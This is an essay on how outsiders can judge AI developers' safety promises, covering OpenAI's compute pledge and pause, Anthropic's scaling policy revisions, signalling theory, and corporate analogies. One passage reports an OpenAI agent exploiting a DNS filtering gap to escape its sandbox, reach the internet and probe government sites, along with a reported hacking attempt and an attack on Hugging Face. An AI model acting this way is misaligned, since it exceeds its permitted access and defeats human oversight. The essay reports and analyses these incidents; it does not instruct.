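In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team never got it. Kahn's sources, who knew the team's work, said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Quartz, the pledge was to run for four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders resigned.

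The exact wording makes this harder to score than the headlines suggest. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, while press accounts often shortened this to 20% of its computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 1,000 by 2027:

Share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023: 20% × 100 = 20 units

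Share of what it had in 2027: 20% × 1,000 = 200 units

As written, OpenAI's pledge was for a fixed amount that would become a shrinking share of the company's resources. OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver it and could have spent most of it late in the period, so the low budget in the first ten months didn't strictly break the pledge.

That defence is weak. Disbanding the team removed the obvious recipient of the computing power, and OpenAI would have needed to say how the rest would reach the same research. Quartz reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. "Unresolved" is the right mark because the usage figures are private and the reports rely on unnamed people, but the evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI did not keep the promise. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how much computing power it has used for this work since July 2023.

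### Anthropic's web page and Google's principles

In early 2025 Anthropic removed the White House commitments from the part of its website that tracked its voluntary promises. After the Midas Project noticed, Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched those commitments. Wang and colleagues later praised an Anthropic page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, and recommended that other companies do the same.

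Anthropic removed the text without announcing it, but the promise stayed in force, so an entry saying the company "dropped" the White House commitments would be wrong. Leaving the episode out would also be unfair to readers, who for a time lost the easiest way to hold the company to those commitments.

Google withdrew its promise on weapons but only partly announced the reversal. Its 2018 AI principles, which followed employee protests over a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. The version it published in February 2025 has no such list. Two executives wrote in a post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. The public therefore knew that Google had revised the principles and could guess at the direction, but people needed a comparison with the archived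 version, like CNN's, to see which exclusion Google had removed.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most disputed entry is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind. Semafor quoted an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

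The old promise had an exception, which belongs in the entry. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people think it was binding. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

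Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its existing protections against misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. Protection of model weights against theft by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation for the industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own and comparable in cost.

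Karnofsky's defence starts with what the old policy would soon have required. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger levels within two years. The safeguards required at those levels would have had to withstand state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to build them in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

He also doubts that a pause by one company would help. Rivals would carry on, and the pause would probably not persuade anyone else of the danger, because a developer can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can show that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position since May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

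He argues that public goals work when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks Anthropic became much better at blocking attempts to extract weapons advice because its policy required it, and staff in many departments knew it did. Requirements that nobody expected to meet had no such effect, and added to the pressure to play down what models could do. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a loosened commitment is a broken one.

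Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to accept much of this. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last option because it is honest. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will also retreat from their promises without adopting the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals at fairly low cost.

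Other critics object to how much trust the new design requires. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects the policy to have some influence, but points out that Anthropic can change it at any time and sees little in it that would bind the company. Karnofsky would dispute "at any time", since this revision took him about a year of effort. That slowness gives some protection against a hasty retreat from the policy, but not much if Anthropic is determined to retreat.

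The timing also supports critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that requirement. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it wasn't a sudden response to one model. Still, a promise like this is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached. Anthropic did keep another promise that February, made when it launched its previous model, by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest one, Claude Opus 4.6.

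Karnofsky makes a good case that the old pause commitment was a poor one, and Anthropic may have been right to withdraw it. A fair record should still show that the commitment lasted 29 months and never took effect. Outsiders should therefore put less weight on the next conditional promise of this kind. They can also expect Anthropic to announce a reversal this large, but not every smaller one, because its long explanation left about two-thirds of the material changes unidentified on Zhu's strict reading.

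The entry should also cover changes made after February. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This change strengthens the policy and partly answers the complaint about self-assessment.

### Goals that Anthropic met, moved and retired

The Roadmap makes record-keeping easier because most of its goals have dates. Anthropic (2026) says the goals may change, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. Anthropic logs each change and keeps the old wording.

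One of Anthropic's goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for breaking through its own safeguards that was at least as good as the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, 87 days early. It ran an automated system against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons, using eight questions from its public contests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of filter and question and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the contests took weeks or months.

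A fair record would mark this promise "kept early" and note that Anthropic judged its own success and had not yet published the detailed account it planned. It would also note that the original goal included chemical weapons, while the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

The same archive includes less clear-cut outcomes. Anthropic finished a report on data retention three days before its deadline, then decided not to set the follow-up goal it had said it would consider. It moved the deadline for a study of extreme security measures from May to September so staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, though it had left out most of the physical security work. Eighteen days after the deadline for another goal, on keeping its models in line with their published principles, Anthropic retired it. Some of that work was complete,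 but Anthropic admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running one of the promised checks on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

The full list shows that Anthropic does most of what it plans, drops or trims some of it, and usually explains why. A critic could cite the retired goal to argue that the company abandons its promises, or a supporter could cite the early success to argue that it exceeds them, but the full list supports neither argument.

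### Scoring without punishing specific promises

Simply counting broken promises rewards vagueness, because a developer can break a promise to run a particular test by a particular date but not a promise to "take safety seriously." Companies judged this way will learn to promise less. The count may also rank companies in the wrong order, because a developer that makes many real commitments and breaks a few is often doing more than one that never makes any.

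The remedy is to score developers against a fixed list of practices instead of their own promises. The list might include outside testing before release, published conditions for halting development, and regular security audits. Suppose it has ten items. Developer A promised eight, kept five, openly withdrew two and silently dropped one. Developer B promised one and kept it. Neither is known to do anything else on the list.

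| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or withdrawn promises | 3 | 0 |
| Share of promises kept | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Listed practices in place | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Withdrawals that the developer disclosed | 2 of 3 | No score |

B looks better than A on the first two measures, although A does five times as much. The third measure corrects this. It gives no credit for a promise alone, so a developer can't raise its score by promising everything and then withdrawing the promises. It also gives no credit for a vague promise, because nobody could tell whether the practice was in place.

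The last row measures candour, which matters most for a continuity claim. B has never withdrawn a promise, so nobody knows whether it would admit to doing so. Leaving its score blank is better than giving it a perfect one. If a number is necessary, a standard correction for small samples is to add one disclosed and one undisclosed withdrawal to every developer's total:

Developer A: (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%

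Developer B: (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2) = 50%

B now scores 50%, which is about right for a company with no history. A scores only slightly higher, and one more silent withdrawal would bring it down to 50% too. Most developers have made checkable promises for only a few years, so their scores will be about as sensitive to a single outcome.

Developers may reasonably disagree with the choice of the ten practices, so the compiler should publish the list before scoring anyone and let developers explain why an item doesn't apply to them. A company that doesn't make images, for example, should neither gain nor lose a point for labelling them. It also helps to rate the difficulty of each promise before its outcome is known, because people tend to decide that a promise was easy once a company has kept it.

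Under this scheme, a developer that openly withdraws a bad promise loses a point if it also stops the promised practice, but gains credit for candour. This addresses much of Karnofsky's complaint that people treat every loosened commitment as dishonourable. It also gives a developer little reason to keep a promise on paper once it no longer intends to honour it.

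## What a reassurance costs the developer

A developer's record of past promises is little help if it has made few. Outsiders can also ask what a developer would lose by giving an assurance it knew was false. A developer is sincere if it believes its claim that its safety policy is unchanged, and insincere if it knows the claim is false. An honestly mistaken developer counts as sincere, so this question won't catch its error.

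### Cheap talk

"Our safety policy has not changed" is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

Cheap talk, in which sending a message costs the speaker nothing, can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled an informed speaker who sends such a message to a listener whose decision affects them both. How much the listener can learn depends on how far their interests differ. In their best-known example, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, the listener wants to match it, and the speaker wants the listener to overshoot by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the listener learns nothing, because the speaker would exaggerate whatever the number was. If it is smaller, the speaker can credibly say "low" or "high", and can be more precise as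 the amount shrinks.

A customer can learn something from a developer's unsupported assurance about reliability, because both want to avoid outages. A regulator who might delay a launch can learn much less from such an assurance about safety policy, because the developer wants to launch whether or not the policy has changed.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows how people can communicate credibly when their interests differ. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to get a degree, so a degree can identify them even if, as Spence assumed, studying doesn't make them more productive. The degree is a costly signal, an act that a sincere speaker can manage but an insincere one would find too burdensome.

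### The separating condition

Let B be what the developer gains if its audience believes it. A signal separates sincere developers from insincere ones when:

Cost to a sincere developer ≤ B < cost to an insincere developer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will earn $100 million from a contract if the customer believes its testing policy is unchanged. The customer asks for complete records of the past year's safety tests. A sincere developer ran the tests and would spend $20 million collecting and redacting the records. An insincere developer skipped many of the tests, and running them late and postponing its launch would cost it $150 million.

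Sincere: 100 − 20 = a gain of $80 million, so it agrees

Insincere: 100 − 150 = a loss of $50 million, so it refuses

Now suppose the developer offers to donate $90 million to safety research instead. The donation costs the sincere developer four and a half times as much as the records did, but it costs the insincere developer $90 million too. Both would still gain $10 million, so both would donate. At $110 million, neither would. Because both would make the same choice whatever the size of the donation, the customer can't use it to tell them apart.

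A reassurance that costs sincere and insincere developers the same amount can still distinguish them if being believed is worth more to the sincere one, for instance because it expects to keep the customer for longer. But being believed may be worth more to the insincere developer, because a developer that has cut its testing has more to fear from scrutiny. If being believed were worth $150 million to that developer and only $100 million to an honest rival, only the insincere developer would donate $120 million to be believed.

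### Sinking costs and tying hands

James Fearon (1997) adapted these ideas to international crises in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government can sink costs by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making it politically damaging to back down later, such as by issuing a public threat. In Fearon's models, governments never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely.

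A developer ties its hands with a promise that would be embarrassing or illegal to break. The cost to an insincere developer is then the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. With B still at $100 million and a penalty of $400 million:

10% chance of being caught: 0.10 × 400 = $40 million, so it makes the false promise

30% chance of being caught: 0.30 × 400 = $120 million, so it doesn't

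The promise starts to distinguish developers who intend to keep it from those who don't once the chance of being caught exceeds 25%. If nobody can check a promise, the expected penalty for breaking it is zero, and the promise is cheap talk regardless of its wording.

The penalty may also be smaller than it looks. International relations researchers often assume that the public punishes leaders who back down, but Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises found little evidence that such punishment mattered much in any of them.

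Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in two respects at once, so there should be four. The speaker can pay now or later, and the cost can be fixed or depend on whether the speaker follows through. The examples in this table apply the idea to AI developers:

| | Fixed cost | Cost that depends on following through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | **Sunk:** computing power already spent on an abandoned training run | **Reducible:** monitoring equipment that is worth its price only if the developer keeps monitoring |
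| Paid later | **Installment:** a lease on monitoring computers that the developer can't cancel | **Tied hands:** a penalty for missing a dated promise |

Most real signals combine several of these costs. The money a government spends to build a military base is sunk, while the money to run it is paid in installments. Quek warns that some installments are only intended, since the sender may stop paying. Such a signal may need a separate commitment to keep paying.

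Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each person read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
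|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat more believable than no cost did, but the difference for installment costs could easily have been chance. Low costs helped only when they were reducible, and Quek suggests that people find it natural for someone to follow through to get their money back.

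That last result is less reliable than it looks. Ratings for reducible costs and tied hands are almost identical at low and high cost. They differ only at zero cost, where both groups read about a threat that cost nothing, but the reducible-costs group rated it 1.34 points lower. The wording may explain this, because that group read that X would get back "a value of 0" if it fulfilled its threat, which may have sounded like a reason not to fulfill it.

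In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read the costless version still found the threat credible. The experiment measured whether people believed the threat, not whether they were right to. A developer's bare assurance may well persuade many people too, but that wouldn't make it better evidence.

### Five acts by developers

| Act | Who bears the cost | Can the developer undo it? | What else could explain it |
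|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI, in lost research time | It can resume at any time but can't recover the lost days | A security gap it had to fix anyway, or political pressure |
| Monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs | OpenAI, for as long as it continues | Yes, without telling anyone | Fear of what its own models might do |
| A published redline | Almost nobody, unless the developer has something to hide | No, once other people have copies | A revision too minor to embarrass anyone |
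| A dated, falsifiable promise | The developer, if it fails and someone notices | Yes, by changing the promise before the date | Work that was nearly finished |
| A clause allowing weaker safeguards if a rival ships first | The public, through extra risk | Yes, by deleting the clause | Candour about competition |

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach the live internet and query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and had itself tried harder to break the system.

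Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an eleven-day suspension. The full pause may have been shorter, since Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September. If so, only the affected run was stopped for all eleven days, and everything else was stopped for about six.

The newspaper Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one, so the company lost research time and probably wasted some computing power. But it kept its sales, because ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers stayed open.

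The main difficulty is that idle computers, like the $90 million donation, cost a careless developer as much as a careful one. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how hard a signal is to send without doing what it stands for. An insincere developer might even pay less, because it could announce a pause and quietly keep training. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but few outsiders could have known if it had.

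OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Condon reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research group Transluce had reported signs that same week that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. A developer with no interest in its safety policy might have paused under those conditions just to limit the damage.

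OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it appeared to. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI would therefore have lost less by pausing if it could use the idle machines to serve customers. It may not have done this, but any estimate of what it gave up should account for whether it did.

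A smaller detail, the timing of OpenAI's alarm, is better evidence about practice. Beijing Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. A developer that had let its monitoring lapse since August could not have caught the agent that way, though it could have invented the times. An outsider with access to the logs could settle whether the times are real.

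The date the pause ended matters as much as the date it began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on 23 October that training had restarted, three weeks after the restart date Radar Digital gives. Anyone who still believed in the pause during those weeks was giving OpenAI credit for holding back training that had already resumed.

A safeguard may not work even if the developer has spent a lot of money and time on it. In August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kahn concluded from the September escape that the August measures were insufficient.

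**The monitoring.** OpenAI's figure is 20% of the computing power used by the monitored activity, and it varies a good deal from one workload to another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, turned this into "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which is too high. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 of them for activity that it monitors:

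Cost of monitoring: 20% × 30 = 6 units

Share of the monitored work and its monitoring together: 6 ÷ 36 ≈ 17%

Share of all the developer's computing power: 6 ÷ 100 = 6%

This is an installment cost of the kind Quek warned about, because OpenAI could reduce it next month by monitoring fewer runs or using cheaper detectors. Neither change would show in the wording of its framework. A monthly figure for the share of runs monitored would be more useful than a single percentage because it would show a cut in coverage.

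OpenAI also needs the monitoring for its own protection. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any company in that position would want better monitoring. In international relations, Dan Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases of governments sinking costs purely as a signal. They argue that governments prefer to spend the money on something useful, such as improving their chances in a war.

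Useful spending is weaker evidence of a developer's motives, but a customer may not care, because monitoring that catches an escaping agent protects people whatever the developer's reasons for buying it. The 20% figure is a weak signal, but that is no reason to want less monitoring.

Other safeguards can inconvenience customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that protections on the released model might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore risks annoying paying users, which is a more convincing sacrifice than computing power because users can confirm the disruption themselves.

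**The redline.** A redline comes closer than the pause to separating sincere developers from insincere ones. A developer with no weakenings to hide can make one in an hour. A developer that weakened its policy but told a customer that nothing changed would be handing over proof that its claim was false, and could lose the contract. A signal is better for being easy for sincere developers to send, as long as insincere ones would lose much more by sending it.

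Readers can also check a redline against the two versions it compares, so they don't have to trust the developer's reasons for publishing it. The main limit is that developers choose when to publish one. Anthropic redlined its smaller revisions but not its largest, perhaps because a redline of a complete rewrite would have been unreadable.

In a September post, OpenAI called safety cases, its written safety arguments for training runs, "an aspirational north star" and said the framework for them was still in progress. Without a date, outsiders can't tell when that promise would be broken. They could check two things if OpenAI instead wrote, "We will publish the framework by 31 January, and will start no large training run after that date without a safety case."

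A date and a clear test make an insincere developer more likely to be caught. They also raise the cost for sincere developers, whose projects can run late. If a sincere developer has a 5% chance of missing the date and the penalty is $400 million, the promise costs it $20 million on average, still well below B in the earlier arithmetic. But if people punish a short delay as harshly as a lie, sensible developers will stop giving dates.

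A developer can also promise something it was about to do anyway. Outsiders should ask how much work remained when it made the promise, because a deadline for something almost finished takes little effort to meet, whether or not the developer is sincere.

**The clause about rivals.** This works against a signal because it lowers the cost of backing down. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Suppose a similar clause would excuse the developer in half the cases where it would otherwise be caught breaking its promise:

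Without the clause: 0.30 × 400 = $120 million, which is more than B

With the clause: 0.30 × 0.5 × 400 = $60 million, which is less than B

The same promise no longer distinguishes sincere developers from insincere ones. The excuse is also most likely to apply when competition is fiercest, which is when customers most need developers to keep the promise.

If a developer would relax its safeguards under competition anyway, readers are better off knowing, so including such a clause has some merit. OpenAI's version also requires a public acknowledgement, which gives outsiders an event to watch for. It is fair to credit the developer with candour and to treat its safeguards as conditional.

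### CSET's examples and what happened to them

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. It lists public commitments to test models as one way to tie hands, investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and research on making models easier to interpret as a reducible cost.

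CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs badly, because the sender bears sunk costs whether or not it backs down. It also doesn't compare that price with what the sender gains by signaling, and the separating condition depends on that comparison. A pledge could therefore count as a costly signal even if the developer would lose less by breaking it than it gained by making it.

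One of CSET's three case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had published a detailed system card for its GPT-4 model, and researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. CSET judged it less successful as a broader sign of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. CSET treated the revenue it gave up as an installment cost, and saw the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid a careless race. (Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

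Leading developers now normally publish system cards, and California law requires a published report with each new frontier model. Publishing a card therefore does less to distinguish a careful company than it did in 2023. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* anticipates this shift by raising the question of how a signal's meaning changes over time. A card's contents can still be informative, as the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 showed.

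The Claude example has held up less well. The installments ended when Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and the delay did not oblige it to hold back again. A year later it launched Claude 3, which it presented as a frontier model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one critic's case that Anthropic's leaders had given investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Defenders replied that Anthropic had actually said something closer to staying at the frontier than staying behind it, and that Claude 3 was only slightly ahead of its rivals.

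The critics are right that the delay was poor evidence of what Anthropic would do later. It was a single decision by a company that had no product yet, and it may also have had ordinary commercial reasons. But the later releases don't show that the original restraint was fake. According to The Next Web, Anthropic again withheld a model, Mythos, from public release in April 2026 because it considered the model too powerful.

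A better example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. A developer willing to drop those limits could have avoided the designation by giving way, so the penalty fell mainly on a company that meant to keep them. Anthropic may also have valued the publicity or the approval of its staff. The refusal was evidence only about those two limits, since Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment a few days earlier.

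### Costs with other purposes

The cost of a reassurance is weak evidence of a developer's motives if the developer would have accepted that cost anyway for publicity, legal compliance or its own security.

Publicity is the most troublesome because it gives developers a reason to exaggerate their sacrifices. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a developer holding back alone can lose ground. That may well be true, but OpenAI also had a reason to stress the disadvantage, since doing so supported a proposal that would require similar sacrifices from rivals. If every developer paused together, each would lose less ground and its pause would be a weaker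 signal, but the public would probably be safer.

An act reveals less about a developer when the law requires it, since a reluctant company would also comply. But legal duties can make a developer's promises more believable by adding a fine for breaking them. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet such duties, so the framework's existence is little evidence of OpenAI's motives. A specific commitment in it deserves more trust than the same sentence in a blog post, provided that a regulator might enforce it.

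A developer that suddenly pays for much stronger security may have learned that its models are more dangerous than it thought. In that case, the spending is good evidence that the developer takes the danger seriously, but equally good evidence that its old arrangements were inadequate. It would therefore count against a claim that nothing has changed.

### Promises that their makers can rewrite

Tying hands works only if the speaker can't easily back out. Most safety frameworks are weak here because the company that makes the promise can also rewrite it, which is how Anthropic could withdraw its pause commitment.

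Rewriting a promise takes time and loses goodwill, as it did for Anthropic, but a developer only has to do it once and can then break the old promise as often as it likes. If a rewrite costs $30 million in lost goodwill, a developer that rewrites first never loses more than $30 million by backing down, even if the original promise carried a larger penalty.

If a developer had to announce any weakening of its policy 90 days before it took effect, customers would have time to leave, and staff and regulators would have time to object. But the developer could delete the notice rule too, unless someone else had to agree. A customer can arrange that by copying the commitments it relies on into its own contract, with the date of the policy version and a right to cancel. The developer could still rewrite its public policy, but it would need the customer's consent to change the contract.

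## How companies' assurances of continuity have turned out

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, too short a time to show how often their assurances of continuity prove true. Annual reports, climate targets, share buyback announcements and earnings calls go back much further, and researchers have compared all four with what the companies did next. None of this research tested the specific claim that a policy had not changed. The cases of WhatsApp and the hospital app Streams are closer, because in both a company gave that kind of assurance about people's data.

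### Changed wording in annual reports

US-listed companies usually start their annual and quarterly reports from the previous year's text. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether changes to that text predict later share prices. It measured how similar each filing from 1995 to 2014 was to the same company's filing a year earlier, then tracked the share prices of the companies whose filings had changed the most and the least.

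The companies that changed their wording did worse. The best of several versions of a strategy that bet against them and bought the companies that had changed little would have earned 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what standard measures of risk explain. Changes to annual reports also predicted later earnings, news and bankruptcies. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, so investors had apparently not compared them with earlier reports, although both were public.

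An edit to a policy can therefore be informative before anyone knows why the company made it. But this depends on companies usually copying the previous text. If a company repeats last year's report and changes one paragraph, somebody probably had a reason. AI developers often rewrite the whole document. In the eight revisions with an account that Zhu traced, they changed two-thirds of the existing commitments, so a reader learns little from one more edit. The finding applies better to small revisions. One worth examining is Anthropic's May 2025 change to a single footnote, which narrowed the group of insiders its security standard had to stop.

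Unchanged wording is less reassuring in a safety framework than in an annual report. A listed company has to report serious new risks, so it is mildly good news when its report doesn't change. But a safety framework can stay the same while the models it covers become more dangerous, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026.

### Climate targets for 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They used data from CDP, which sends companies the same climate questionnaire every year, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

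A target counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had not met it. It counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it before 2021 without meeting it, but still answered the rest of the questionnaire.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
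| Failed | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

For every company that reported missing its target, between three and four dropped theirs. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the airline Finnair as an example. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year, and the company had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Someone who read only the new targets would have thought Finnair was becoming more ambitious, and that may have been true.

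Dropping a target quietly doesn't prove that the company missed it. Where a disappeared target was for a total amount of emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the company's own figures, and 63% of those companies would have missed. The other 37% had apparently stopped talking about a target they went on to meet. If the same split held for all 320:

Disappeared and missed: 63% × 320 ≈ 202

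All missed: 202 + 88 = 290, or 28% of the 1,041 companies

The true failure rate would then be more than three times the 8% companies reported. The pandemic doesn't explain the silence, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. All three companies that the media covered (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) were among the 26. Across the whole group, missing the targets had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing them had improved both sentiment and ratings. But around the time of the news stories, shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4% and 6% relative to the returns expected from market movements. Two companies are too few to prove much, but Jiang and colleagues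 reasonably worry that the public ends up punishing companies that admit failure.

Companies' targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure and less often in those with a freer press. One proposed explanation is that companies under more pressure lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. If so, a law that makes AI developers publish goals should also make them publish the results.

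The researchers could see the disappearances only because CDP asked the same question each year. Customers and journalists can do the same with an AI developer by listing every dated goal, asking about each one when it falls due, and continuing to ask after the developer has replaced it. Anthropic makes this easier by logging the goals it retires.

### Buybacks and the idea of decoupling

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea of decoupling in 1977, drawing on research in schools. Schools adopted formal standards that satisfied governments and local communities and protected the schools' reputations, but they kept those standards apart from the classroom, which let teachers carry on much as before.

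Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, looked for the same gap in share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. In the late 1980s investors were pressing managers to show that they weren't wasting money, and buybacks became a popular response. The 412 large American companies in the sample adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years.

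Many of the plans were only partly carried out. In an average year, a company with an open plan bought 9% of the shares available under it. The companies' earlier plans had left an average of 57% of the shares unbought. The same researchers had previously found that 54% of long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to performance, never awarded any shares.

Companies bought fewer of the promised shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, for instance by also chairing it or by having taken office before most of the directors joined. They also bought fewer when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own plans, which suggests that boards learn from one another that companies face few consequences for not following through.

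A company's record was a weak guide to how much stock it would buy back. Westphal and Zajac estimated that a company that had awarded nothing under an earlier incentive plan bought about one percentage point less a year than one that had awarded everything, compared with the average of nine. A history of unfinished buybacks had a similarly small effect, which in most versions of the analysis could have been due to chance. An AI developer's record of keeping promises may be a better guide to whether it will keep its next one, but the buyback results are a reason not to rely on that record too heavily.

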